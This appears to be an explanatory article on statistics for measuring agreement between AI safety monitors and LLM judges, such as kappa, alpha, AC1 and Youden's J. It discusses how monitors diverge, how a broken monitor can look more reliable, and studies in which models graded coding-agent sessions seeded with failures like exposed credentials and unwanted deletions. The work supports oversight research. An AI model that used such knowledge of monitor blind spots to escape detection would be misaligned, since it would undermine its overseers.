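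Suppose two monitors give each of 100,000 transcripts the same severity score. One flags scores of 7 or more, which is 2,000 transcripts, and the other flags scores of 6 or more, which is 5,000. They split on 3,000 transcripts and have a kappa of 0.56. Two other monitors each flag 3,500 transcripts, with 2,000 flags in common, so they also split on 3,000 and have a kappa of 0.56. The first pair would stop splitting if one monitor moved its cut-off by a point, whereas the second pair disagrees about which transcripts are serious.

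The direction of the splits distinguishes the two pairs. In the pair with identical scores, one monitor raises all 3,000 of the flags that only one monitor raises, and the bias index is 0.03. In the other pair, each monitor raises 1,500 flags that the other doesn't, and the index is 0. Kowalska and colleagues describe a related check called maximum kappa, the highest kappa possible given how often each rater uses each verdict. It is 0.56 for the monitors with identical scores, so their difference in strictness accounts for the whole shortfall from 1. For the other pair it is 1, so strictness accounts for none of that pair's shortfall.

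Signal detection theory also separates a change in threshold from a loss of skill. A monitor that only lowers its threshold catches more harm but also raises more false flags. The textbook version of the theory assumes that scores for harmless and harmful cases follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if one monitor in the running example lowered its threshold until its specificity fell to 95%, its sensitivity would rise from 80% to about 89%. The pair would then have 6,820 splits, compared with 6,825 if specificity fell to 95% and sensitivity stayed at 80%. Overseers therefore cannot tell from the number of splits whether a monitor has become more cautious or less skilled. They would need to test it on transcripts known to be harmful.

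Kappa also depends on whether raters find the same cases difficult. Suppose raters recognise 80% of cases with certainty, guess on the same difficult 20%, and see equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Each is right 90% of the time, and Uebersax's model gives a kappa of 0.80. If each rater were still right 90% of the time but their errors were independent, kappa would be 0.64. Uebersax concluded that many combinations of skill, difficulty and prevalence can produce the same kappa, so nobody can infer the raters' quality from kappa alone.

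### Is dependence on prevalence a defect?

Some statisticians think critics have made too much of these paradoxes. Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue again that any reasonable measure must take account of prevalence, because the same level of agreement can be good or bad depending on how common each verdict is. If two raters each say yes to half of all cases, 80% agreement is fairly good. If each says yes to 90%, then 80% is the lowest agreement possible, because each says no to only 10% of cases and so they can disagree on at most 20%. Kappa is then −0.11, which seems right, while adjusted kappa is 0.60.

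Fred Hoehler made a related objection in 2000. According to Burn and colleagues, he argued that adjusted kappa corrects for the same factors that kappa was designed to control for. The running example supports his objection, since the broken monitor has an adjusted kappa of 0.96.

Erdmann and colleagues make kappa's behaviour less puzzling by interpreting it as a measure of reliability, meaning the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from real differences between cases. On this reading, a kappa of 0.03 means that only 3% of the variation in the monitors' flags reflects whether transcripts are harmful. That is a fair description, since each monitor raises 1,998 false flags for every 80 true ones. Someone deciding how much to trust a flag should want a measure that falls as harm becomes rarer.

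Kappa's dependence on prevalence does cause trouble for an alarm. Kappa falls from 0.030 to 0.015 if the second monitor's sensitivity halves. It also falls to 0.015 if both monitors perform as before and the share of harmful transcripts drops from 0.1% to 0.05%. An overseer therefore can't tell from kappa alone whether a monitor has started missing harm or there is less harm to find. Positive agreement has the same problem, since it falls to 0.035 in both cases. Vach's defence holds for a researcher describing raters in one known population, but an overseer usually doesn't know the prevalence and cannot assume that it stays constant.

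Prevalence affects the number of splits much less. The number falls only from 3,948 to 3,934 when the amount of harm halves, so a large change probably comes from the monitors or the harmless transcripts.

### Six AI judges of safety

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues reported both distortions among six AI judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026). The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all older than today's leading models.

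The judges read requests and GPT-4o mini's responses to them. Of the requests, 300 were in a category called operational misuse, which covers automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 were about violence and other overt harms. The researchers translated everything from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. The judges answered yes or no on six criteria for each response: whether it was safe, was helpful, refused the request, explained its decision, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details well.

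The table gives each judge's average agreement with the other five on whether a response was safe:

| Judge | Operational misuse: kappa | Operational misuse: raw agreement | Violence: kappa | Violence: raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.09 | 79.2% | 0.58 | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.07 | 84.7% | 0.47 | 87.1% |
| Haiku | 0.05 | 44.9% | 0.58 | 90.3% |
| Command A | 0.10 | 84.7% | 0.50 | 91.0% |
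| Llama | 0.05 | 84.6% | 0.54 | 91.7% |
| Gemma | 0.02 | 84.6% | 0.64 | 92.8% |

Gemma agreed with the other judges 84.6% of the time but had a kappa of 0.02, because most judges called nearly every response safe. Answers were more evenly mixed on whether a response explained its decision. On that question, GPT-4o mini agreed with the others slightly less often, 82.9% of the time, but had a kappa of 0.63.

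Refusals of operational-misuse requests were so rare that tiny changes had large effects. To compare all six judges at once, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. For refusals it was 0.60 in Arabic, with 99.8% agreement, and 0.05 in Telugu, with 99.2%. On safety, alpha was slightly below 0 in all six languages for operational misuse and between 0.42 and 0.61 for violence. (The published French and Farsi results for operational misuse are identical on every criterion, which is probably a copying error.)

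The researchers also checked whether each judge gave the same response the same verdict across languages. On the safety of operational-misuse responses, Command A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. Haiku's verdicts matched only 80.0% of the time, but its alpha was 0.58 because it used both verdicts often.

A low coefficient did sometimes reflect heavy disagreement. For the violence category in English, the judges agreed on cultural sensitivity only 54% of the time, and alpha was 0.03. Positive and negative agreement would help distinguish this case from one where judges agree on nearly everything except the rare verdict.

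Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that raw agreement can greatly overstate how consistent judges are, and they recommend reporting it alongside a measure corrected for chance. Their results also show why an overseer needs the raw figures. Haiku and Llama have the same kappa, 0.05, on the safety of operational-misuse responses, but Haiku agrees with the other judges about half as often as Llama does. The published averages imply that the other five judges agreed with one another about 93% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from Haiku.

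Haiku called most of these responses unsafe on the ground that an AI model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The judges' instructions gave this some support, since their examples of unsafe content included advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could do damage. The study had no reference verdicts to show which judges were right, and the majority may have been wrong. In one case, the AI system predicted a loan applicant's credit score without explanation or disclaimer. Gemini called the English response safe and its Hindi translation unsafe, and a human reviewer agreed with the "unsafe" verdict.

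## Do Krippendorff's alpha and other coefficients solve the problem?

In its basic form, Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious and needs a verdict from both raters on every case. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction, so it suits monitors that give severity scores or sometimes fail to answer. But alpha still falls when harm is rare. Gwet's AC1 avoids that fall, but it can give almost the same high score to two good monitors and to two monitors whose flags are unrelated.

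### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general formula:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Kappa can take the same form, but alpha measures observed and expected disagreement as average distances between scores. Observed disagreement is the average distance between two scores for the same case. To find expected disagreement, Krippendorff pools the scores from all raters and cases and averages the distance between every pair. Alpha is 1 if raters always match and 0 if two scores for the same case are, on average, as far apart as two scores picked at random from the pool.

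Suppose two monitors score four transcripts for severity:

| Transcript | First monitor | Second monitor | Distance if any difference counts as 1 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The averages in the last row are the observed disagreement. The pool contains the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which form 28 pairs. In 24 of those pairs the two scores differ, so the expected disagreement is 24/28, or 0.857, if any difference counts as 1. The average squared distance over the 28 pairs is 320/28, or 11.43. The two versions of alpha are therefore:

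- with any difference counting as 1: 1 − 0.5/0.857 = 0.42
- with squared distances: 1 − 2.5/11.43 = 0.78

Squared distances give a higher alpha because the monitors' disagreements are small compared with the spread of scores in the pool. The overseer could get a third value of alpha by first turning the scores into flags with a cut-off of 7. Only the 8 then becomes a flag, so the monitors disagree on one transcript in four. The expected disagreement is also one in four, because 7 of the 28 pairs in the pool contain that flag, so alpha is 0.

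Krippendorff's alpha can use different measures of distance between labels, depending on the kind of data. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers sort 12 items into categories numbered 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced quantities. The observers' labels are the same in all three cases, so a team should choose the distance before it sees the results.

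Squared distances can also conflict with how an overseer uses the scores. In the Apollo dataset, the scores of 1 and 5 for the website token have a squared distance of 16, while the scores of 6 and 7 for the production pipeline have a squared distance of 1. Yet only the second pair falls on opposite sides of a cut-off of 7. The package *krippendorffsalpha* lets users define their own distance, so an overseer could give more weight to differences that cross the cut-off.

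Alpha also works for any number of raters, even if some verdicts are missing. Krippendorff weights the pairs so that each verdict counts once, whether a transcript has two verdicts or five. A transcript with only one verdict drops out because there is no second verdict to compare it with. An overseer whose third monitor sometimes times out can still calculate alpha for the whole set. The result could mislead if the monitor times out mostly on long, difficult transcripts, because monitors may disagree most on those.

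### Alpha for yes/no verdicts

When raters only answer yes or no, the formula becomes:

alpha = 1 − (number of verdicts − 1) × splits / (yes verdicts × no verdicts)

Krippendorff illustrates this with two observers who judge ten items and disagree on four. Of their 20 verdicts, 6 are yes and 14 are no, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (6 × 14), or 0.095. Scott's pi, which also pools the observers' verdicts, is 0.048 for the same data. Alpha is slightly higher because it corrects for small samples, and the gap shrinks as the number of verdicts grows.

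The two monitors in the running example give 200,000 verdicts, of which 4,156 are flags, and they disagree 3,948 times. Alpha is 1 − 199,999 × 3,948 / (4,156 × 195,844), or 0.03, and differs from pi by less than 0.00001. Alpha therefore falls with prevalence just as pi and kappa do. Gwet (2015) writes in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* that alpha handles missing ratings and many types of data but does not deal with this paradox.

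### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, starts from a different idea of chance. Kappa calculates chance agreement as if any verdict might be random. Gwet, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), assumes instead that raters know the right answer in some cases and toss a fair coin in the others. Two raters agree by chance only if their verdicts match and at least one of them guessed. The calculation has four steps:

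1. If at least one rater tosses a coin, the two verdicts match half the time.
2. Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates how often guessing happens from the mix of answers. Coin tosses would produce equal numbers of yes and no, so a very uneven mix suggests little guessing. If p is the average share of yes verdicts, the estimate is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when half the verdicts are yes and 0 when all verdicts are the same.
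3. Chance agreement is half of that estimate, or 2p(1 − p).
4. AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the running example p is 2.078%, so the formula implies that at least one monitor guessed on 8.1% of transcripts and that the two agreed by chance on 4.07%. AC1 is (0.9605 − 0.0407) / (1 − 0.0407), or 0.96.

Gwet tested AC1 and kappa on simulated raters who each guessed on 5% of cases, with 95% of cases positive. Kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 39%, depending on the sample size, while AC1 was never off by more than 1%. But the simulated raters guessed exactly as AC1 assumes. Vach and Gerke object that Gwet also defined the "true" value within the framework used to derive AC1, so AC1 could be expected to come closest.

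The coin-toss model fits the two monitors in the example poorly. A monitor that guessed on 4% of transcripts and was right about the rest would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%. The two monitors have a specificity of 98%, but their sensitivity is only 80%. AC1 hardly reflects the missed harm because only 0.1% of transcripts are harmful. If the second monitor's sensitivity halved to 40%, AC1 would still be 0.96.

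### The coefficients side by side

The choice of coefficient matters little when raters use all the categories fairly often. Gwet applied five chance-corrected coefficients to Krippendorff's 12-item example, and they ranged only from 0.74 to 0.78. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.42 to 1. The coefficients can differ much more on other data. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* (2018) applied 20 coefficients to four datasets and found very different values for the same data.

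The gap is very large in the running example. The table also includes two pairs for comparison. In one, the monitors flag at the same rate but at random. The other is the original pair after the second monitor has stopped flagging.

| Measure | Chance agreement when both work | Both work | Random flags at the same rate | Second monitor stops flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | No correction | 96.1% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
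| Cohen's kappa | 95.9% | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 95.9% | 0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted kappa | 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 4.1% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The large differences in the "both work" column come entirely from the assumptions about chance. Kappa assumes that unrelated raters each keep their own flagging rate, and alpha assumes that they all draw from one pool of verdicts. Adjusted kappa assumes that they flip a fair coin on every case, and AC1 assumes that they do so on a few. Kappa and alpha are only slightly higher for the working pair of monitors than for the random pair. Adjusted kappa and AC1 each give the two pairs the same value to two decimal places, and both rise when a monitor breaks.

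None of these coefficients gives the probability that a split involves real harm. Their formulas use only the verdicts, so the monitors would have the same scores whether 32 or 3,000 of their 3,948 splits involved real harm. To calculate that probability, an overseer needs to know how common harm is and how often each monitor misses it or flags something harmless.

### The dispute over chance agreement

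Supporters of AC1 point to data in which raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is close to 0. In Gwet's example, two raters both say yes to 118 of 125 people and disagree on the other seven. Pi is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, found the same pattern among psychiatric patients in Thailand. One pair of interviewers assessed ten patients for dependent personality disorder. One interviewer diagnosed it in one patient and the other in none. They agreed on 90% of the patients, but kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues concluded that AC1 was superior and encouraged researchers to use it, or at least to report it alongside kappa.

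In both examples, however, the raters never agree on the rare verdict. Gwet's two raters give seven "no" verdicts between them, never about the same person. A high score reasonably reflects how often the raters match, but it is misleading as a measure of whether they can pick out the unusual cases, which is what a monitor is for.

Vach and Gerke trace the problem to the term that Gwet calls chance agreement. If two raters each say yes at rate p, this term is 2p(1 − p), which is how often they would *disagree* if their verdicts were unrelated. In the running example it is 4.07%, matching the 4,070 splits expected by chance. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. As a result, for a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as one verdict becomes rarer, whereas kappa falls. If two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree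 as little as those rates allow, AC1 is still 0.76.

On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.76 would count as "substantial" agreement. Vach and Gerke argue against applying those labels to AC1 and against pressing researchers to replace kappa with it, though they leave open whether AC1 has a separate use with its own scale. No such scale seems to have been widely adopted. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* (2025), a study of growth marks in children's teeth, reported AC1 alongside a version of kappa because AC1 had no thresholds of its own.

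### A test against known answers

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the coefficients on more than 300 human raters, who judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. They designed the task so that a rater who had to guess would choose between the two longest bars. Two raters would then agree by luck on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore calculated chance agreement as twice the number of wrong agreements, and subtracted it from total agreement to get the true reliability.

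They resampled the verdicts into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions varied in difficulty, in the number of possible answers and in how evenly the right answers were spread, from 50–50 to 99–1. The table shows how well several measures tracked the true reliability:

| Measure | Share of variation in true reliability explained | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 13 |
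| Gwet's AC1 | 72% | 9 |
| Bennett's S (same as adjusted kappa for yes/no verdicts) | 69% | 10 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 31% | 32 |

Kappa and alpha did worst because they greatly overestimated chance agreement. Their formulas implied 57%, but it averaged 13%. When the split of right answers went from 50–50 to 99–1, the average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, although true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Chance agreement was actually caused by difficulty, which none of the formulas properly accounted for.

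This is good evidence that kappa can badly understate how often raters reach the right answer together, but weaker evidence for using raw agreement or AC1 to oversee monitors. The comparison favoured raw agreement, because the researchers calculated true reliability by subtracting a usually small amount from it. The raters also didn't know which answers were common, so they had no reason to favour one. A monitor may well expect harm to be rare, and a faulty one may label everything harmless. Zhao and colleagues suggest further experiments with raters who have such expectations, including AI raters.

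In the running example, doubling the wrong agreements and subtracting them gives the working monitors a true reliability of 96.0%. If the second monitor stops flagging, the figure rises to 97.9%, so this standard of reliability, like raw agreement, can improve when a monitor breaks.

The two sides also mean different things by reliability. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), which continues the critics' case, reports that Krippendorff acknowledged in 2013 that alpha does not measure agreement between raters, and presents this as a damaging concession. But Krippendorff had already explained in 2011 that alpha is 0 when observers cannot distinguish between cases. Such observers can still match 96% of the time, as the random monitors do. Zhao's experiment measured how often raters agreed on the right answer, so it could not settle whether alpha is a good measure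 of how well they tell cases apart.

### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

A team that knows the right answers for a test set can measure sensitivity and specificity instead of agreement, but one judge may have the higher sensitivity and another the higher specificity. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper by researchers at Meta, recommend combining the two into a single number:

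Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Balanced accuracy is J on a different scale, so both rank judges in the same order. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random or never flags. Each monitor in the running example has a J of 0.78 and a balanced accuracy of 0.89. Neither number depends on the share of harmful cases in the test set, as long as those cases are equally hard to spot.

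Collot and colleagues want judges that can show which AI models misbehave more often. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of its responses and another in 2%. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would flag 2.78% of the first model's responses and 3.56% of the second's. Both figures are too high because of false flags, but the gap between them is 0.78 percentage points, the true gap of one point multiplied by J. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference between models.

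The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 violated a safety policy. The kappas in the table follow from their counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False flags, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa with the labels | 0.38 | 0.42 |
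| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on both accuracy and kappa, but it misses 16 more violations than judge A, which is the better choice for comparing models. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy. Collot and colleagues did not include kappa, alpha or AC1 in the simulation. Their main objection to agreement coefficients is that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known.

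J also falls when a monitor loses sensitivity, even though the number of splits barely changes. If the second monitor's sensitivity halves, its J falls from 0.78 to 0.38. But to measure this, the team has to keep testing the monitor on transcripts known to be harmful, which take work to collect.

J is less suited to choosing a monitor for deployment, because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. A monitor with 90% for both has a J of 0.80, slightly higher than 0.78. On the 100,000 transcripts, it would catch ten more harmful ones but raise 9,990 false flags instead of 1,998. At ten minutes each, the extra false flags would take 1,332 hours to read. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the ten transcripts could do, which J doesn't measure.

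### Which measure suits which purpose

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) suggests reporting two or more measures, which should support the same conclusion. That is sensible when both verdicts are common. When harm is rare, kappa can be 0.03 and AC1 0.96 for the same monitors, so a team first has to decide what it wants to know.

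| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Compare severity scores, or verdicts from panels with missing answers | Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance chosen in advance |
| See whether two particular monitors pick out the same cases | Cohen's kappa, with positive agreement and the raw counts |
| Describe how often raters match when both verdicts matter equally | Raw agreement, with AC1 if raters are likely to guess on hard cases |
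| Choose a judge to compare how often AI models misbehave | Youden's J or balanced accuracy |
| Choose a monitor for deployment | Sensitivity and specificity, weighed by the cost of each kind of error |
| Notice a change in monitors already at work | The number of splits and each monitor's flagging rate, against a baseline |

Alpha and AC1 are no better than kappa for a rate alarm. When the second monitor's specificity falls to 95%, the number of splits rises by 73%, but alpha only drops from 0.03 to 0.01 and AC1 from 0.96 to 0.93.

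## How much do AI monitors and human reviewers normally disagree?

Published studies report disagreement rates from almost zero to half of all cases. The rate depends a lot on whether a study compared a model with itself, two models, two people, or a model with a person.

### One model against itself

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges decide which of two chatbot answers was better, or call a tie. Each judge saw every pair of answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero, settings that many researchers expect to make verdicts repeatable. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed on two benchmarks of chat prompts:

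| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so its verdicts there were close to random. Ayyagari ran every judge on one cloud platform and did not establish what caused the inconsistency. The platform may have reused some stored responses, in which case the true disagreement rates are higher.

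Yagubyan's 13.6% is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's own majority, so it is not comparable with these percentages. If 10% of the verdicts on a question differ from the majority, two runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Yagubyan's main experiment also used a temperature of 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1.

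How often a judge disagrees with itself also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* ran each of three judges three times under identical conditions and measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, it fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. On the summary task, a majority vote over Qwen 3's three runs had a balanced accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 79.4% for a single run and 79.2% with random sampling switched off.

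A vote of this kind removes random variation but doesn't change how strict a judge is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, compared 11 judges at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000. A harsh judge will therefore stay harsh however often someone reruns it, and the paper concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate".

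### Sixteen monitors on the same coding sessions

The July 2026 test by Apollo Research shows how widely strictness can vary when models monitor coding agents. The researchers took real coding sessions from their own collection and from a public dataset called SWE-chat. An AI model inserted a failure into each session: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, an unwanted deletion, an ignored instruction or a broader safety or security problem. A filter removed sessions that looked implausible, leaving 2,904.

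Sixteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI read each full session and scored its severity from 1 to 10 against a written rubric. They were told which type of failure to grade, but not what the editing model had inserted or where. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models low ones.

Apollo published individual scores for two sessions, one with the website token and one with the production pipeline:

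| Model | Website token | Production pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 8 | Not given |
| Apollo's reference score | 2 | 8 |

With a cut-off of 7, two of the eight models would flag the website token, so 12 of the 28 pairs of models would split on it. With a cut-off of 5, 15 pairs would split. For the production pipeline, 12 of the 21 pairs would split at a cut-off of 7, but only six would at a cut-off of 5, because every model except Sonnet 4.6 would then flag it. A baseline therefore holds only for the cut-off at which the overseer measured it.

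The models' written reasons help explain the gaps. Claude models often identified a violation but discounted it heavily if the work looked local or internal, or if the agent had only planned the action. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations the least, while GPT-5.4 Nano built worst-case scenarios out of routine actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash often graded whether the agent had finished its task instead of looking for violations. Some models scored mild failures too high and severe ones too low, so an overseer couldn't align their scores by adding or subtracting a constant.

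The models agreed far better on which sessions were worse than others. Apollo measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the sessions in the same order. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 among the Sonnet and Opus models. That level of agreement helps an overseer who wants to read the 50 worst sessions. However, two monitors can rank sessions identically and still split on many yes-or-no verdicts if one is stricter. Apollo left the analysis of those verdicts to later work, so its study doesn't provide a split rate.

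Larger and newer models gave more stable scores when Apollo repeated the test, so rerunning the biggest models gained little. More accurate models also tended to be more stable. Averaging different models consistently worked better than averaging several runs of one model, because the scores of a strict model and a lenient one partly offset each other. Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation with the reference scores of any single model, at 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92. The lowest average error was 0.90 points for a single model and 0.82 for a trio. Apollo chose and tested these combinations on the same sessions, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller in practice.

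Averaging monitors' scores can bring them closer to the reference score, but it can also hide a correct warning. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro average 3.7 on the website token, much closer to the reference score of 2 than GPT-5.5's 7. On the production pipeline they average 6, which is further from the reference score of 8 than GPT-5.5's score alone. With a cut-off of 7, GPT-5.5's score would have triggered an alarm for the pipeline incident, but the average would not have.

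The main weakness of the study, as Apollo acknowledges, is that AI models also produced the reference scores. These models worked in several stages of scoring and review and knew which failure each session contained. Apollo refined the process until the scores matched its researchers' intuitions in 99 of 100 sessions that they checked by hand. Even so, a monitor could do well by sharing the reference models' habits. The rank correlation between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was 0.93, higher than any model's correlation with the reference scores. The study's claims about accuracy and averaging depend on the reference scores, but its findings about differences in strictness and the stability of repeated runs do not.

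### Automated safety judges

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five AI models, with and without documents to consult, and had three specialised safety judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the responses. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of responses, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. These rates and the kappas imply that LlamaGuard and WildGuard disagreed on about 10% of responses, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma on about 14%, and ShieldGemma and WildGuard on about 16%.

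The similar overall rates hide large differences by topic:

| Topic | LlamaGuard flags | ShieldGemma flags | WildGuard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 8.2% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |

ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of them mentions fraud or financial crime, which probably explains why it flagged so few responses in that category. ShieldGemma and WildGuard must disagree on at least 22% of responses about financial crimes, because their flagging rates differ by that much. For abuse, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1.5%. If users began asking more about financial crimes, the overall disagreement rate would probably rise even if neither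 model changed.

General-purpose models can disagree more. Yagubyan's two OpenAI judges agreed on only 76% of comparisons between closely matched answers, with a kappa of 0.51. The six judges in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues had kappas as low as 0.02, but mainly because nearly all verdicts were the same, which makes agreement by chance likely.

### People against people, and against models

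Human reviewers also disagree about whether agents acted safely. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators each labelled the same 160 agent transcripts safe or unsafe and disagreed on 32 (20%). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators judged 216 records of agents using computers and disagreed on only six (3%). The *LPS-Bench* annotators used a safety criterion specific to each case, while the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* annotators had to decide more broadly whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries throughout the interaction.

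How often raters disagree can depend as much on the question as on the raters. Annotators in *AgentBoundary* (2026) scored agents' work from 0 to 3 on two scales. Pairs of annotators gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agents' tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness.

Disagreement between a model and a person is best compared with disagreement between two people. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the AI judge, GPT-5.4, disagreed with individual annotators in 21.9% of comparisons, only slightly more often than the annotators disagreed with each other. But it also disagreed with both annotators on 19 of the 128 transcripts where they gave the same verdict. No third person read those transcripts, so the study cannot show whether another human would have disagreed as often.

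*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, in which three trained annotators and 54 AI models each scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. The paper placed 27 of the models within or above the normal human range, with kappas from 0.75 to 0.81 against the annotators. The weakest model, with one billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.005.

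Nine other models passed an initial test of correlation with the human scores but failed the test of agreement. To illustrate, Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its agreement, measured by kappa, is only 0.45. They also caution that a model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may be more reliable, or may be missing subtleties on which careful readers disagree.

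Judging an answer is fairly concrete when there is a reference answer to compare it with. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder judgment, whether a chatbot responds safely to someone with symptoms of psychosis. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their disagreements to produce a consensus. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with that consensus with a kappa of 0.75, Qwen with 0.68 and Kimi with 0.56. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.74 against the consensus, no better than Gemini alone.

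Agreement with the two raters' consensus depended heavily on the question. Gemini matched it perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished the user's delusion. The per-question figures are imprecise because each is based on only 64 responses. The raters had advice from clinicians but no clinical training, so their consensus may contain mistakes.

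Two smaller studies allow further comparisons. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two AI judges and three people look for unsafe content in 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and an AI judge check 90 chatbot responses for violations of a rubric. The kappas from all four studies are:

| Task | Two people | Model and person | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a reference answer | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.81 for the best 27 models | Not reported |
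| Judging responses to users with psychosis | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75, against the human consensus | 0.51 to 0.70 |
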